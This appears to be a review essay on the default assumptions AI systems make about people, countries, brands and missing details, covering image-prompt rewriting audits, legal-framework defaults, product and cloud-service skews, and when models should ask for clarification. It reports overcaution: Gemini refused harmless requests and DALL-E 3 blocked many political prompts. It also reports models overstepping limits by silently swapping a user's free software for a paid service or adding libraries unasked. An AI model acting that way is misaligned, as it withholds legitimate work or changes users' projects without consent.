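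On 23 February, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests for which that was clearly inappropriate. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google would keep pictures of people switched off until it had improved the feature and tested it extensively.

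Raghavan did not say whether this tuning had changed the image model, the prompt rewriting or both. In Robertson's test, Gemini introduced its pictures as "diverse" senators, a word that was not in the request. This is consistent with a language model having rewritten the prompt, but does not prove it.

Some users accused Google of anti-white bias, and Musk called the company's programming racist. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the pictures as often downplaying or ignoring white people. Robertson instead objected that showing women of colour as nineteenth-century senators erases the discrimination that kept them out of office.

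There was also a good case for the original aim. Raghavan argued that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want people of only one ethnicity. Robertson cited an earlier Washington Post investigation in which prompts for "a productive person" produced only white people, nearly all men, while prompts for "a person at social services" produced people of colour.

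Rewriting can help with requests like these. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had language models modify prompts for three image models, which made the pictures more varied and less biased without changing the image models. The results occasionally departed from what users wanted when their prompts were elaborate, and the method was still limited in representing disability.

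Much of the disagreement concerned different kinds of request. Neither "someone walking a dog" nor "a German soldier from 1943" mentions ethnicity, but the army and the date in the second rule out most of the variety that Gemini supplied. A rule that only checks whether a prompt names a race or gender, which is how OpenAI described its 2022 technique, would treat both requests alike.

The request "an American woman" is harder to fill in, because no single appearance is correct and a handful of pictures cannot represent the population. A former Google employee posted results for this request that seemed to show few or no white women. If those results were typical, the default was as narrow as one that showed only white women, even though it was meant to add variety.

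Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a memo to staff and promised structural changes and better testing before launches (Michigan Public, 2024). That August, *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its next image model, measured the age, gender and skin tone of people in pictures from generic prompts. One measure counted prompts whose pictures all fell into a single category. This can detect a lack of variety, but not variety added where it is historically inaccurate. OpenAI introduced a test for ahistorical outputs in 2025, and governments later reacted to altered depictions of historical figures.

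### The WORLDVIEW audit

The Gemini pictures were easy to recognise as wrong, but rewriting can also add plausible details that go unnoticed. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) found that when DALL-E 3 rewrote prompts about people from different countries, it often added words such as "traditional" and "diverse", along with ages, genders and ethnicities. These words were associated with the content of the pictures, but the study could not establish whether they had caused it.

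In September 2026, Urman and colleagues introduced WORLDVIEW, a set of prompts for auditing the rewriting stage. They wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday life, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 areas including work, housing, politics and religion. Each prompt has a baseline version that names no country and 31 versions that each name a place and use a language spoken there, such as a request in Italian for a living room in Italy. The full set therefore has 280 × 32 = 8,960 prompts.

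The researchers sent all the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and collected the revised prompts and the pictures. DALL-E 3 refused some requests, especially political ones. It blocked 72 percent of the political prompts about China in Chinese, but fewer than 17 percent of those about English-speaking countries. The audit could not examine rewrites of prompts that a system refused.

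### Markedness and flattening scores

The contextual markedness score measures how far a rewrite for a named place is from the rewrite of the same prompt without one:

markedness = 1 − cos(e(baseline rewrite), e(rewrite for the place))

Here e is an encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a score of 0 means the encoder detects no difference in meaning. A place's score is the average over its prompts.

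A high score is not necessarily bad, because a living room in Egypt may well differ from one in Finland. Naming any place also changes a prompt's meaning somewhat, and two rewrites of the same prompt can differ by chance. Comparing scores across places is therefore more informative than looking at any single score.

The cultural flattening score measures whether the language model keeps adding the same few words for a place, whatever the topic. The researchers first list the words that appear in a rewrite but not in the original prompt, leaving out place names and common words such as "the". They then give each word a distinctiveness score, which is high if the word is common in rewrites for that place and rare in rewrites for others. Two shares follow from this:

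prevalence = share of the different words added for a place that are highly distinctive

spread = share of prompts that gain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

A word counts as highly distinctive if its score is in the top quarter for that system.

One prompt in the audit is "a lawyer in Finland", written in Finnish. GPT-Image's rewrite describes a lawyer in a dark suit and tie with a briefcase, standing in a Nordic street of snow-dusted buildings with a hint of the Finnish flag. To calculate markedness, the encoder compares this text with the rewrite of "a lawyer". The flattening calculation excludes "Finnish" because it is a place name, but the added words it counts include "suit", "briefcase" and "Nordic". "Nordic" is one of the ten most distinctive words for Finland, so this prompt counts towards spread. If 252 of the 280 prompts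 gained at least one such word, spread would be 0.90. With a prevalence of 0.18, the flattening score would be 0.54.

Urman and colleagues write that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but their formula averages the two and does not require both to be high. Values of 0.18 and 0.90 give the same average as two values of 0.54. A high score can therefore come almost entirely from a few words that appear everywhere. Urman and colleagues say they chose this average to penalise unbalanced values, but a geometric mean, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, would penalise them more.

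### What the rewrites added

When a prompt named no country, the rewrites were most similar to those for the United States, which had the lowest markedness in all three systems, with scores from 0.21 to 0.31. Britain came next at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finnish-language prompts about Finland had the highest markedness, up to 0.47 with DALL-E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high.

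Countries ranked differently on flattening, which was highest for Switzerland and the Nordic countries, reaching 0.55 for Finnish prompts written in Swedish, and lowest on average for the United States, Germany and Romania. In the Swiss and Nordic cases, only 15 to 22 percent of the added vocabulary was distinctive, but 77 to 96 percent of prompts gained at least one of the top ten words. The high scores therefore come far more from repetition than from unusual vocabulary. Rewrites for China and Ukraine contained more distinctive words, but these tended to appear where they suited the topic.

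The most distinctive words in DALL-E 3's rewrites show what this repetition looked like.

| Place and language of the prompt | Five most distinctive words |
|---|---|
| Finland, Finnish | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine |
| Switzerland, German | alps, chalet, alpine, snow, lake |
| Egypt, Arabic | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya |
| Mexico, Spanish | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel, picado |
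| United States, English | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket |

When asked for a person doing sports in Egypt, DALL-E 3 rewrote the prompt to describe a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background. In another rewrite, it placed an Australian opposition politician in front of the Sydney Opera House with a koala nearby. The American list also contains clichés, such as eagles and picket fences, but the low flattening scores suggest they appeared less indiscriminately.

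Rewrites also added details about people when the prompt didn't include a country. DALL-E 3 rewrote "a family" as an East Asian mother and a white father with a Black daughter, a South Asian son and a Middle Eastern toddler. Imagen rewrote "a couple" as a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset. The family fits OpenAI's stated policy of varying people whom the user has not described, but there is no sign that such a policy explains why Imagen made the couple a man and a woman.

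### Whether rewriting changes the pictures

A stereotyped rewrite may not be what caused a stereotyped picture, since the image model might have drawn snow for Finland from the original prompt too. In the commercial systems, prompts with more marked rewrites tended to produce pictures that differed more from the baseline, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.50. That pattern could appear even if the rewriting model and the image model had just learned the same stereotypes.

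To separate the two, Urman and colleagues used SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, openly available image models with no rewriting stage. They gave each model the original prompt and GPT-Image's rewrite of it, and kept all other settings the same. A vision model then described the pictures, and the researchers measured how far these descriptions were from those of the baseline pictures. The table gives the median distances.

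| Place | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewrite | SDXL, original | SDXL, rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.583 | 0.660 | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| Britain | 0.588 | 0.698 | 0.647 | 0.708 |
| India | 0.692 | 0.743 | 0.775 | 0.780 |
| United States | 0.529 | 0.627 | 0.601 | 0.647 |

The distance rose in every row, although the increase for India with SDXL was too small to rule out chance. The same image model drew both versions under the same settings, so the rewritten words, not the model's own stereotypes, must have caused the consistent difference between them.

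The pictures also changed in line with the rewrites. With FLUX.2, the word "jack", as in the Union Jack, appeared in descriptions of 11.7 percent of the British pictures from original prompts and 39.8 percent of those from rewrites. Deserts went from none of the Australian pictures to 14.3 percent. India was a partial exception, because the image models already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, while the rewrites added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

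Flattening in the pictures also rose, from an average of 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with FLUX.2. Some individual scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The researchers may have added prevalence and spread for the pictures without halving the sum, so these scores are not comparable with those for the rewrites.

The test covers four places, using only English prompts and rewrites from a single system. Urman and colleagues extended it to Switzerland and separated the effect of translating a prompt from that of rewriting it. Rewriting an English prompt about Switzerland added lederhosen and fondue, so the effect extends beyond English-speaking countries. For Finland and Egypt, the audit shows what the rewrites contained but not how much they changed the pictures.

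The choice of language model matters too. The researchers used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, to write GPT-Image's revisions, and ChatGPT users may get rewrites from a different one. The image models have also changed since then, and OpenAI's *Image generation* guide now directs developers to versions of GPT-Image-2.5. The rewrites were much longer than the original prompts, so some of the overall distance could come from added detail of any kind. A comparison with equally long rewrites that avoid national symbols would show how much, although length alone doesn't easily explain the additional flags and deserts.

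The result suggests that a developer could retrain the image model and still leave a stereotype in place. If the rewritten prompt includes snow, a model that follows instructions well will draw snow. Changing the system prompt is much cheaper than retraining, but Urman and colleagues did not test whether it would be enough.

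## What text assistants assume about countries, people and products

A model's assumptions can be harder to notice in text than in images. If a model adds snow to a picture of a Finnish lawyer, viewers can see the snow, but an answer about overtime pay may follow American law throughout without mentioning the United States.

### Which country's law an answer describes

To audit chatbots, Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about matters such as income tax, the minimum wage, public pensions and patients' rights, without naming any country, law or agency. A bilingual researcher produced English and Chinese versions of each. The audit covered seven models, four from American companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B).

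Every model answered every prompt in both languages, first with no added system prompt, then with one asking for a direct and concise answer, and then with one demanding a single best answer. This produced 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator labelled them all without seeing which model had written which. A second person relabelled 150 and agreed with the first on 83 percent. Wang and Suresh did not use a judge model because it might have shared the default assumptions of the models they were testing.

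The table combines the seven models and gives the percentage of answers that relied on each country's rules.

| System prompt | Language | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| None added | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Direct and concise | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
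| Direct and concise | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| One answer only | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5 percent of answers to English prompts used an American framework and 53.3 percent of answers to Chinese prompts used a Chinese one. In English, the requirement tripled the American share and almost eliminated comparisons between countries. It had a much smaller effect in Chinese, where about half of the answers already relied on Chinese rules without it.

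The 74.5 percent figure therefore applies to a chatbot pushed to commit to an answer. Without that push, most English prompts received a comparison or a general explanation. Asking for brevity did little to change this, since the direct and concise condition produced almost the same American share as no system prompt.

The developer's home country mattered much less than the prompt's language. Across the three conditions, the Chinese companies' models used Chinese rules in about 3 percent of their answers to English prompts, and the American companies' models used American rules in less than 1 percent of their answers to Chinese prompts. All seven models used Chinese rules more often in Chinese and American rules more often in English, whatever the system prompt.

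### Why language is a poor guide to location

Most people who write in Chinese live in China, so a chatbot that guesses a user's country from language alone will often be right. But its errors repeatedly affect the same people. A nurse who has moved from Chengdu to Toronto may ask about parental leave in Chinese because it is easier, but needs the Canadian rules every time. International students and people who grew up speaking another language at home are in a similar position.

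A guess about the user's country is less reliable in English, because most English speakers live outside the United States. Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 report that accountants in Canada were correcting AI tax guidance that applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers. Someone who follows the wrong country's rules may search for an agency that does not exist where they live, or miss a benefit they could claim. Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask for the user's location or say which country an answer covers.

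The audit shows an association between language and country, but it cannot isolate the effect of language. The two sets of prompts also differed in wording. One Chinese prompt used *xingzheng fuyi* (administrative reconsideration), the name of a specific procedure in mainland Chinese law. The Chinese prompts were in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Companies that run models for customers may also add hidden instructions about location. Repeating the test with traditional characters and several independent translations would help separate these explanations.

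The results also come from bare phrases such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", but real users often write more and may mention where they live. Wang and Suresh did not study whether users notice when the model assumes the wrong country, or whether they act on the answer.

### Which users a default answer suits

Questions can leave out more than the country. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 questions from five collections used to test language models. GPT-4o classed 76 percent of the questions as open-ended and 18 percent as missing information essential to an answer.

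The researchers then tested which users GPT-4o's default answers suited. For each attribute, such as age or expertise, they selected up to 1,000 questions where that attribute mattered, and GPT-4o answered them without knowing anything about the user. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated how relevant each answer would be to different users on a scale from 1 to 5. For example, it rated one explanation of distillation in machine learning separately for a complete beginner, an expert and the levels in between. Because the answer stayed the same, any difference in its ratings came from the change of user.

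The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. They also appeared to suit Western cultural settings, middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults best. These ratings rely on Gemini's estimates of what each group needs, so the researchers also asked people to rate answers to 25 questions for each of three attributes. The correlation between the human ratings and Gemini's was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for economic circumstances, so the finding about income is the least reliable. These findings all concern a 2024 model and are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

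The study also suggests why developers might overlook such patterns. In a comparison on 100 questions, raters who knew nothing about the user preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 to 40 percent, with the rest tied. When the raters and both models received details about the user, GPT-4o won by 53 to 33 percent. A developer who tests only questions without such details could choose the model that serves a particular person less well.

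*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,936 questions for which a good answer depends on who is asking. Location mattered for 419 of them, such as a request for reliable mobile carriers. Given only the question, four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5 27B) produced answers that fitted the user's location about 10 percent of the time on average. They mostly described the United States or another Western country instead. When the researchers stated the location, the share that fitted rose to 99.7 percent.

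A judge model picked the place each answer seemed most tailored to, so the 90 percent counted as misses could include general answers as well as ones that named the wrong country. The 10 percent score also depends on where the imagined users lived, and would presumably have been much higher if they had all been American.

Models can fill some gaps more safely than others. For questions where a health condition mattered, 74 percent of the answers were suitable even though the models had no information about the user, probably because cautious advice suits many conditions. No recommendation of a mobile carrier is similarly safe, because a company that operates in one country is useless to a customer in another.

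Many chatbots can draw on earlier conversations, which might reveal where a user lives. When Okite and colleagues gave the models a past conversation with indirect clues, such as references to local shops, 83 percent of the answers fitted the location. But the models easily missed the clues among other material. Across all kinds of user information, Qwen3.5 27B scored 47.5 percent with a history of 200 conversations, barely more than the 46.1 percent it scored with none.

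Systems that search a user's history did no better on the hardest questions, because they look for conversations on a similar topic. A chat about groceries may reveal the user's country without resembling a question about phone contracts. The researchers chose clues unlike the questions and surrounded them with more similar conversations, so ordinary histories may be easier to search.

### Animal characters in children's stories

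A bear in a story can be male, female or neither, so a model that picks one isn't making an error, as it would be if it applied the wrong tax law. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) examines how often models choose each, using 23,800 stories from six models. Each prompt asked the model to continue the start of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere. The researchers varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, then used software to identify the pronouns that referred to the animal.

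Overall, 40.6 percent of the animals were male and 2.2 percent were female. The other 57.2 percent were neutral, which nearly always meant that the story used "it" or repeated a phrase such as "the pig". The last column of the table shows the female share excluding neutral animals.

| Author | Neutral (%) | Male (%) | Female (%) | Female share of gendered animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
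| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| People in a survey | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |

The last row comes from about 1,300 people who completed a nearly identical story for The Pudding (2025), a data journalism publication. They were mostly its readers and followers, not a random sample. The animals in their stories always went to the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8 percent of the animals were female, about a fifth of the share in the survey.

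The Pudding also examined animals in 300 popular children's books. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), most of the 13 most common animals were usually male, including more than 90 percent of frogs and wolves. Cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. These figures cover only animals with a stated gender, so they are not directly comparable with the models' overall shares. Still, the models largely did not reproduce these exceptions. They made 96 percent of birds and 82 percent of cats gender-neutral, although cats still accounted for more than half of the few female characters.

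Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers encourage neutral language to avoid bias, and argue that this erases female characters. The study did not test where the models' neutral language comes from, and the table supports the argument only in part. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, but the balance of females and males among its gendered animals was nearly the same as among those that people wrote. GPT-5.1 and Gemini were the least neutral and hardly ever made an animal female. Giving neutral animals a gender in the same proportions as these two models do would add mostly males.

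Gender-neutral characters can nevertheless hide the imbalance between males and females. OLMo 3's share of male animals is less than a third of the survey's, but its share of females is also much lower, so the drop in males is not necessarily progress. The male share also differs between the two OpenAI models, at 40 percent for GPT-4o and 65 percent for the newer GPT-5.1. A parent who makes bedtime stories with a chatbot could get a different gender mix of animals after an update.

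### Brands in product recommendations

Defaults also influence which companies get customers. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 product categories. When asked to name a running shoe brand, the models most often named Nike. When they first recommended several brands and then had to pick one, they most often chose Brooks. The top answer changed in this way in 26 of the 42 categories, including from Chrome to Firefox for browsers and from Google to DuckDuckGo for search engines.

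A brand's default share depends on how the request is phrased. The brand that a model named first appeared in 83 percent of its recommendation lists but was its final pick only 31 percent of the time. The final pick was often a specialist brand, and models from different companies tended to choose the same specialist brands.

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, found that well-known brands have an advantage in longer answers. They asked three search assistants 80 Italian shopping questions that named no brand, covering insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. They repeated the questions with and without web search and with different descriptions of the buyer, which produced 19,200 answers. They measured popularity by how often people in Italy searched for a brand on Google. With web search on, the most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times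 as often as the average brand.

Web search did not reduce this advantage. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred when the assistant did not search the web and 0.89 more when it did. One reason may be that a model can include brands it already knows in its search. For travel questions, GPT-5.5's first search contained 45 percent of the most popular brands it later mentioned, compared with 7 percent of the least popular. Two of the three buyer descriptions reduced the advantage of popular brands, perhaps because they gave the assistant something more specific than popularity to match.

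Popular brands may also be better, so Monaco and colleagues changed only the names in an experiment. Four models ranked five product pages, one of which carried either its real brand and product name or invented ones. That page ranked 0.44 places higher with its real names. Rewriting its text to be clearer or more authoritative, without changing the facts, moved it by only about 0.02 places. When the researchers put other companies' brands on the page, the more popular brand did not rank significantly higher than the less popular one, but both ranked above the invented brand.

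Having a known brand seems to matter most when product descriptions are the same. In an extreme case reported in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose among ten products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from fictional brands, and recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. A cautious shopper might do the same, since an unfamiliar name gives no assurance that the company exists. But this preference puts a new company with a good product at a disadvantage that better-written descriptions do little to reduce.

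### Cloud services and software libraries

A shopper sees the brand in an answer, but someone who asks for working code may hardly notice which services it uses. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven models, most of them from 2024, to write programs for 30 purposes. Google supplied the service in almost 79 percent of the speech-recognition programs. Amazon's services appeared in more than 30 percent of the cloud-hosting programs, close to its 32 percent share of the cloud market. Microsoft's Azure appeared in only 2 percent, although its market share was 23 percent.

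Market share is an imperfect benchmark here because it reflects spending by companies of every size, whereas the prompts asked for short Python programs and specified "open-source services", which could have steered the models away from some providers. The gap for Azure is still very large, and the researchers could not identify its cause.

The researchers also gave the models programs that already used a particular service and asked for changes such as fixing a bug. In about 2 percent of more than 570,000 answers, the model replaced the service with another provider's. One of the researchers had seen this in their own work, when they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash for help with debugging and it replaced the free Dragonfly software with a paid Google service. In a small study, 87 percent of participants did not notice such a replacement and accepted the code.

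Newer coding agents, which can carry out a whole programming task, also have strong defaults. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four agents, built on models from two providers, on choices such as how to name the fields in a program's output. With no similar code to follow, the agents made the same choices in 359 of 360 runs, but when the existing code did the opposite, they followed the existing code in 359 of 360. These choices concerned coding style, not which company to use, but the results suggest that defaults measured in an empty project may not predict what agents choose in an established one.

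Coding agents seem to follow similar conventions when they choose software libraries (packages of ready-made code). *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents mostly used the libraries that are standard for each programming language, such as React for TypeScript. Agents can add a library as one step in a larger plan without asking the user to approve it. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study, notes that researchers have paid little attention to which libraries agents import and whether the agents tell the user.

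### Skewed recommendations and commercial intent

These studies show that some companies appear more often than others, but the reason is not clear from the skew alone. Establishing commercial intent would require evidence of a developer's actions, such as accepting payment for recommendations or choosing training data to promote a product. A model's preference for its developer's own products would be weaker evidence, and results on whether models have this preference are mixed.

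Parikh found that, when asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 percent of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15 percent. This clear preference could come from training that teaches a model its own name and maker. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of promoting the company's products.

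The older coding results are similarly ambiguous. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured Google in 8 of the 15 kinds of program for which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered a service. But Meta's Llama model also favoured Google over Amazon, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's model used Google in 98.6 percent of its speech recognition programs. When models replaced one provider's service with another's, none favoured Microsoft, not even those from OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a major investor.

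Parikh's study of open models shows how a skew can develop without anyone promoting a brand. It compared successive training stages of three models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. The main change came with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. When the choice was between the brand that models usually name and the brand they usually pick, this stage raised the probability of choosing the usual pick by 11 to 24 percentage points.

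The training data contained almost no examples that could have taught this directly. In the 260,000 pairs used for the OLMo 3 models, Parikh found that only three preferred answers and one rejected answer to relevant requests named the favoured brand first. The same training stage also changed choices unrelated to brands. The probability that the smaller OLMo 3 model would answer "pesto" when asked to choose a sauce rose from 27 to 67 percent.

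Parikh suspects that the models pick up these brand preferences from other models used to choose the better training answers. GPT-4o did this for Tulu 3, one of the three models. Where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tulu originally favoured, preference training shifted Tulu towards GPT-4o's choice by 8 percentage points. The estimate is rough because Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the training data. If Parikh is right, one company's model can change which brands another organisation's model recommends, even if neither developer intended to favour any brand.

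## When a model asks, states an assumption or proceeds silently

A chatbot that needs to know a user's country can ask, and a coding agent can check with the user before it adds a paid service. But a question takes the user's time, and most details a request leaves open aren't worth asking about. A model therefore has to notice what is missing and decide whether to raise it.

### The ask-or-proceed rule

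Suppose a model's best guess about a missing detail is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs the user L minutes, and a question takes c minutes to read and answer. If the model proceeds, the user loses (1 − p)L minutes on average. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, the user loses c minutes. The model should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > c

Suppose a chatbot is 90 percent sure which country a user means, and asking would take half a minute. If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, proceeding without asking loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute on average, so the chatbot should ask. If a wrong guess wastes three minutes, proceeding loses only 0.3 minutes on average, so it should go ahead. The two options are equal when a wrong guess wastes five minutes.

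The rule can also be written as p < 1 − c/L, so the confidence a model needs to proceed without asking depends on how much time a mistake would waste. If a question takes half a minute, the model should ask when it is less than 95 percent sure if a mistake would waste ten minutes, but only when it is less than about 83 percent sure if a mistake would waste three.

The question of when software should act and when it should ask is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) discusses how to combine automation with user control, using a meeting-scheduling program as its example. Horvitz's analysis uses two probability thresholds to separate acting, asking and doing nothing, according to lecture slides by Mutlu.

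*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general version of this rule to language models. The value of a question is the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. The model asks only if this value exceeds the burden of asking. The simple rule is the special case in which the answer removes all doubt. If an answer only raised p from 0.90 to 0.95, it would save (0.95 − 0.90) × 10 = 0.5 minutes on a ten-minute mistake, just enough to make up for the time spent asking.

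Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. Some of those alternatives had the model ask whenever its stated confidence fell below a fixed level, which the researchers had to tune separately for each task.

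### What the rule leaves out

The simple rule covers one gap and one question, but most requests have many gaps, and how much each one matters depends on what the user wants the result for. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a family having breakfast. A model could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

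The rule also treats the model's first answer as final. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that a user may correct a wrong guess, which gives the model the same information as answering a question would have. When they allowed corrections that took little effort in a question-answering test, their method calculated that asking first often had no advantage. Someone who wanted a blue car and got a red one can see the mistake at once and correct it with one word.

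Corrections only work if the user notices the error. The money that a worker fails to claim after reading another country's rules belongs in L, but that loss doesn't show up in the conversation. A developer who estimated L from complaints and corrections would set it too low, and the model would ask too rarely about the errors that are hardest to spot. The rule also adds up everyone's lost minutes regardless of who loses them, although the model may guess wrong for the same users every time.

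### Detecting a gap by reasoning

One way to find a gap in a request is to have the model reason about what is missing. Su and Cardie (2026) tested this in *Knowing but Not Showing* with 1,000 questions, 575 of which people had labelled ambiguous. "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", for example, has different answers in the United States and Britain. The researchers asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous, and most recognised between 60 and 80 percent of the ambiguous ones.

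When the same models were only asked to answer the questions, they almost always answered directly. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5 percent of their responses to ambiguous questions. They asked even less often when the researchers supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, apparently because the passages made a question look answerable.

Acting on every "ambiguous" label would not have solved the problem, because most of the models also gave that label to many clear questions. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers, but they did not test this. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

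Agents that use software tools may also guess when a tool requires a value the user never gave. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier research in which agents tended to make up such values instead of asking for them.

### Detecting a gap by sampling

Another method is to run the same request several times and compare the answers. If they differ, the request probably has more than one reasonable reading, and the model can ask which the user meant. This works well for code, because a computer can run the programs on the same inputs and group those that behave alike.

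Richter and Papadakis showed in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (July 2026) that this method misses many gaps. They used versions of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B wrote ten programs for each of the 378 exercises. Depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved alike on 50.3 to 73.0 percent of the exercises. With 25 programs per exercise, the range was still 23.8 to 61.6 percent.

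Agreement is harmless if the shared reading is the one the user wanted, but on 23 to 55 percent of the flawed exercises, all ten programs behaved alike and were wrong. For example, one of the original MBPP exercises asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's tests expected the largest whole number.

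Default distributions can explain the result. Sampling reveals a gap only if the model fills it in different ways, so the method fails where the default is strongest. Ten samples have about a 60 percent chance of missing a reading that the model chooses 5 percent of the time. A developer would need about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a reading that the model chooses 1 percent of the time. Richter and Papadakis estimate that taking that many samples for each of the 378 exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost more than $391, compared with $1.30 for one sample of each.

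Disagreement between samples is still informative when it occurs. On average, the programs differed more on flawed exercises than on the originals, and asking about those differences helped. On the ambiguous exercises, the questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4 to 51.3 percent, still below its 75.8 percent on the originals. The model could only ask about differences between the programs it had written, so if two wrong programs differed only in how they handled an empty list, it asked about empty lists.

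The flaws in these exercises were deliberate, and contradictory instructions may be rarer in practice than missing ones. Still, the findings suggest that a chatbot that nearly always assumes American law would pass a sampling check on the questions where it most needs to ask which country the question concerns.

### What deep research agents do

Deep research agents search for sources over many steps and write a long report with citations, so a wrong assumption at the start can waste a lot of work. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) starts with 176 cases in which junior researchers had to reword a question to such an agent and add information. The first version lacked limits such as a period or place in 45 percent of cases, precise terms in 37 percent, and preferences about the answer in 33 percent.

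Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests and gave the edited questions to three agents. They labelled each response "Ask" if the agent asked for clarification instead of answering, "Assume" if it stated an assumption and went ahead, and "Unaware" if it showed no sign of noticing the gap. The table gives the percentages for questions with all three kinds of information removed.

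| Agent | Test | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| DR Tulu-8B | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
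| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| Tongyi-DR | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

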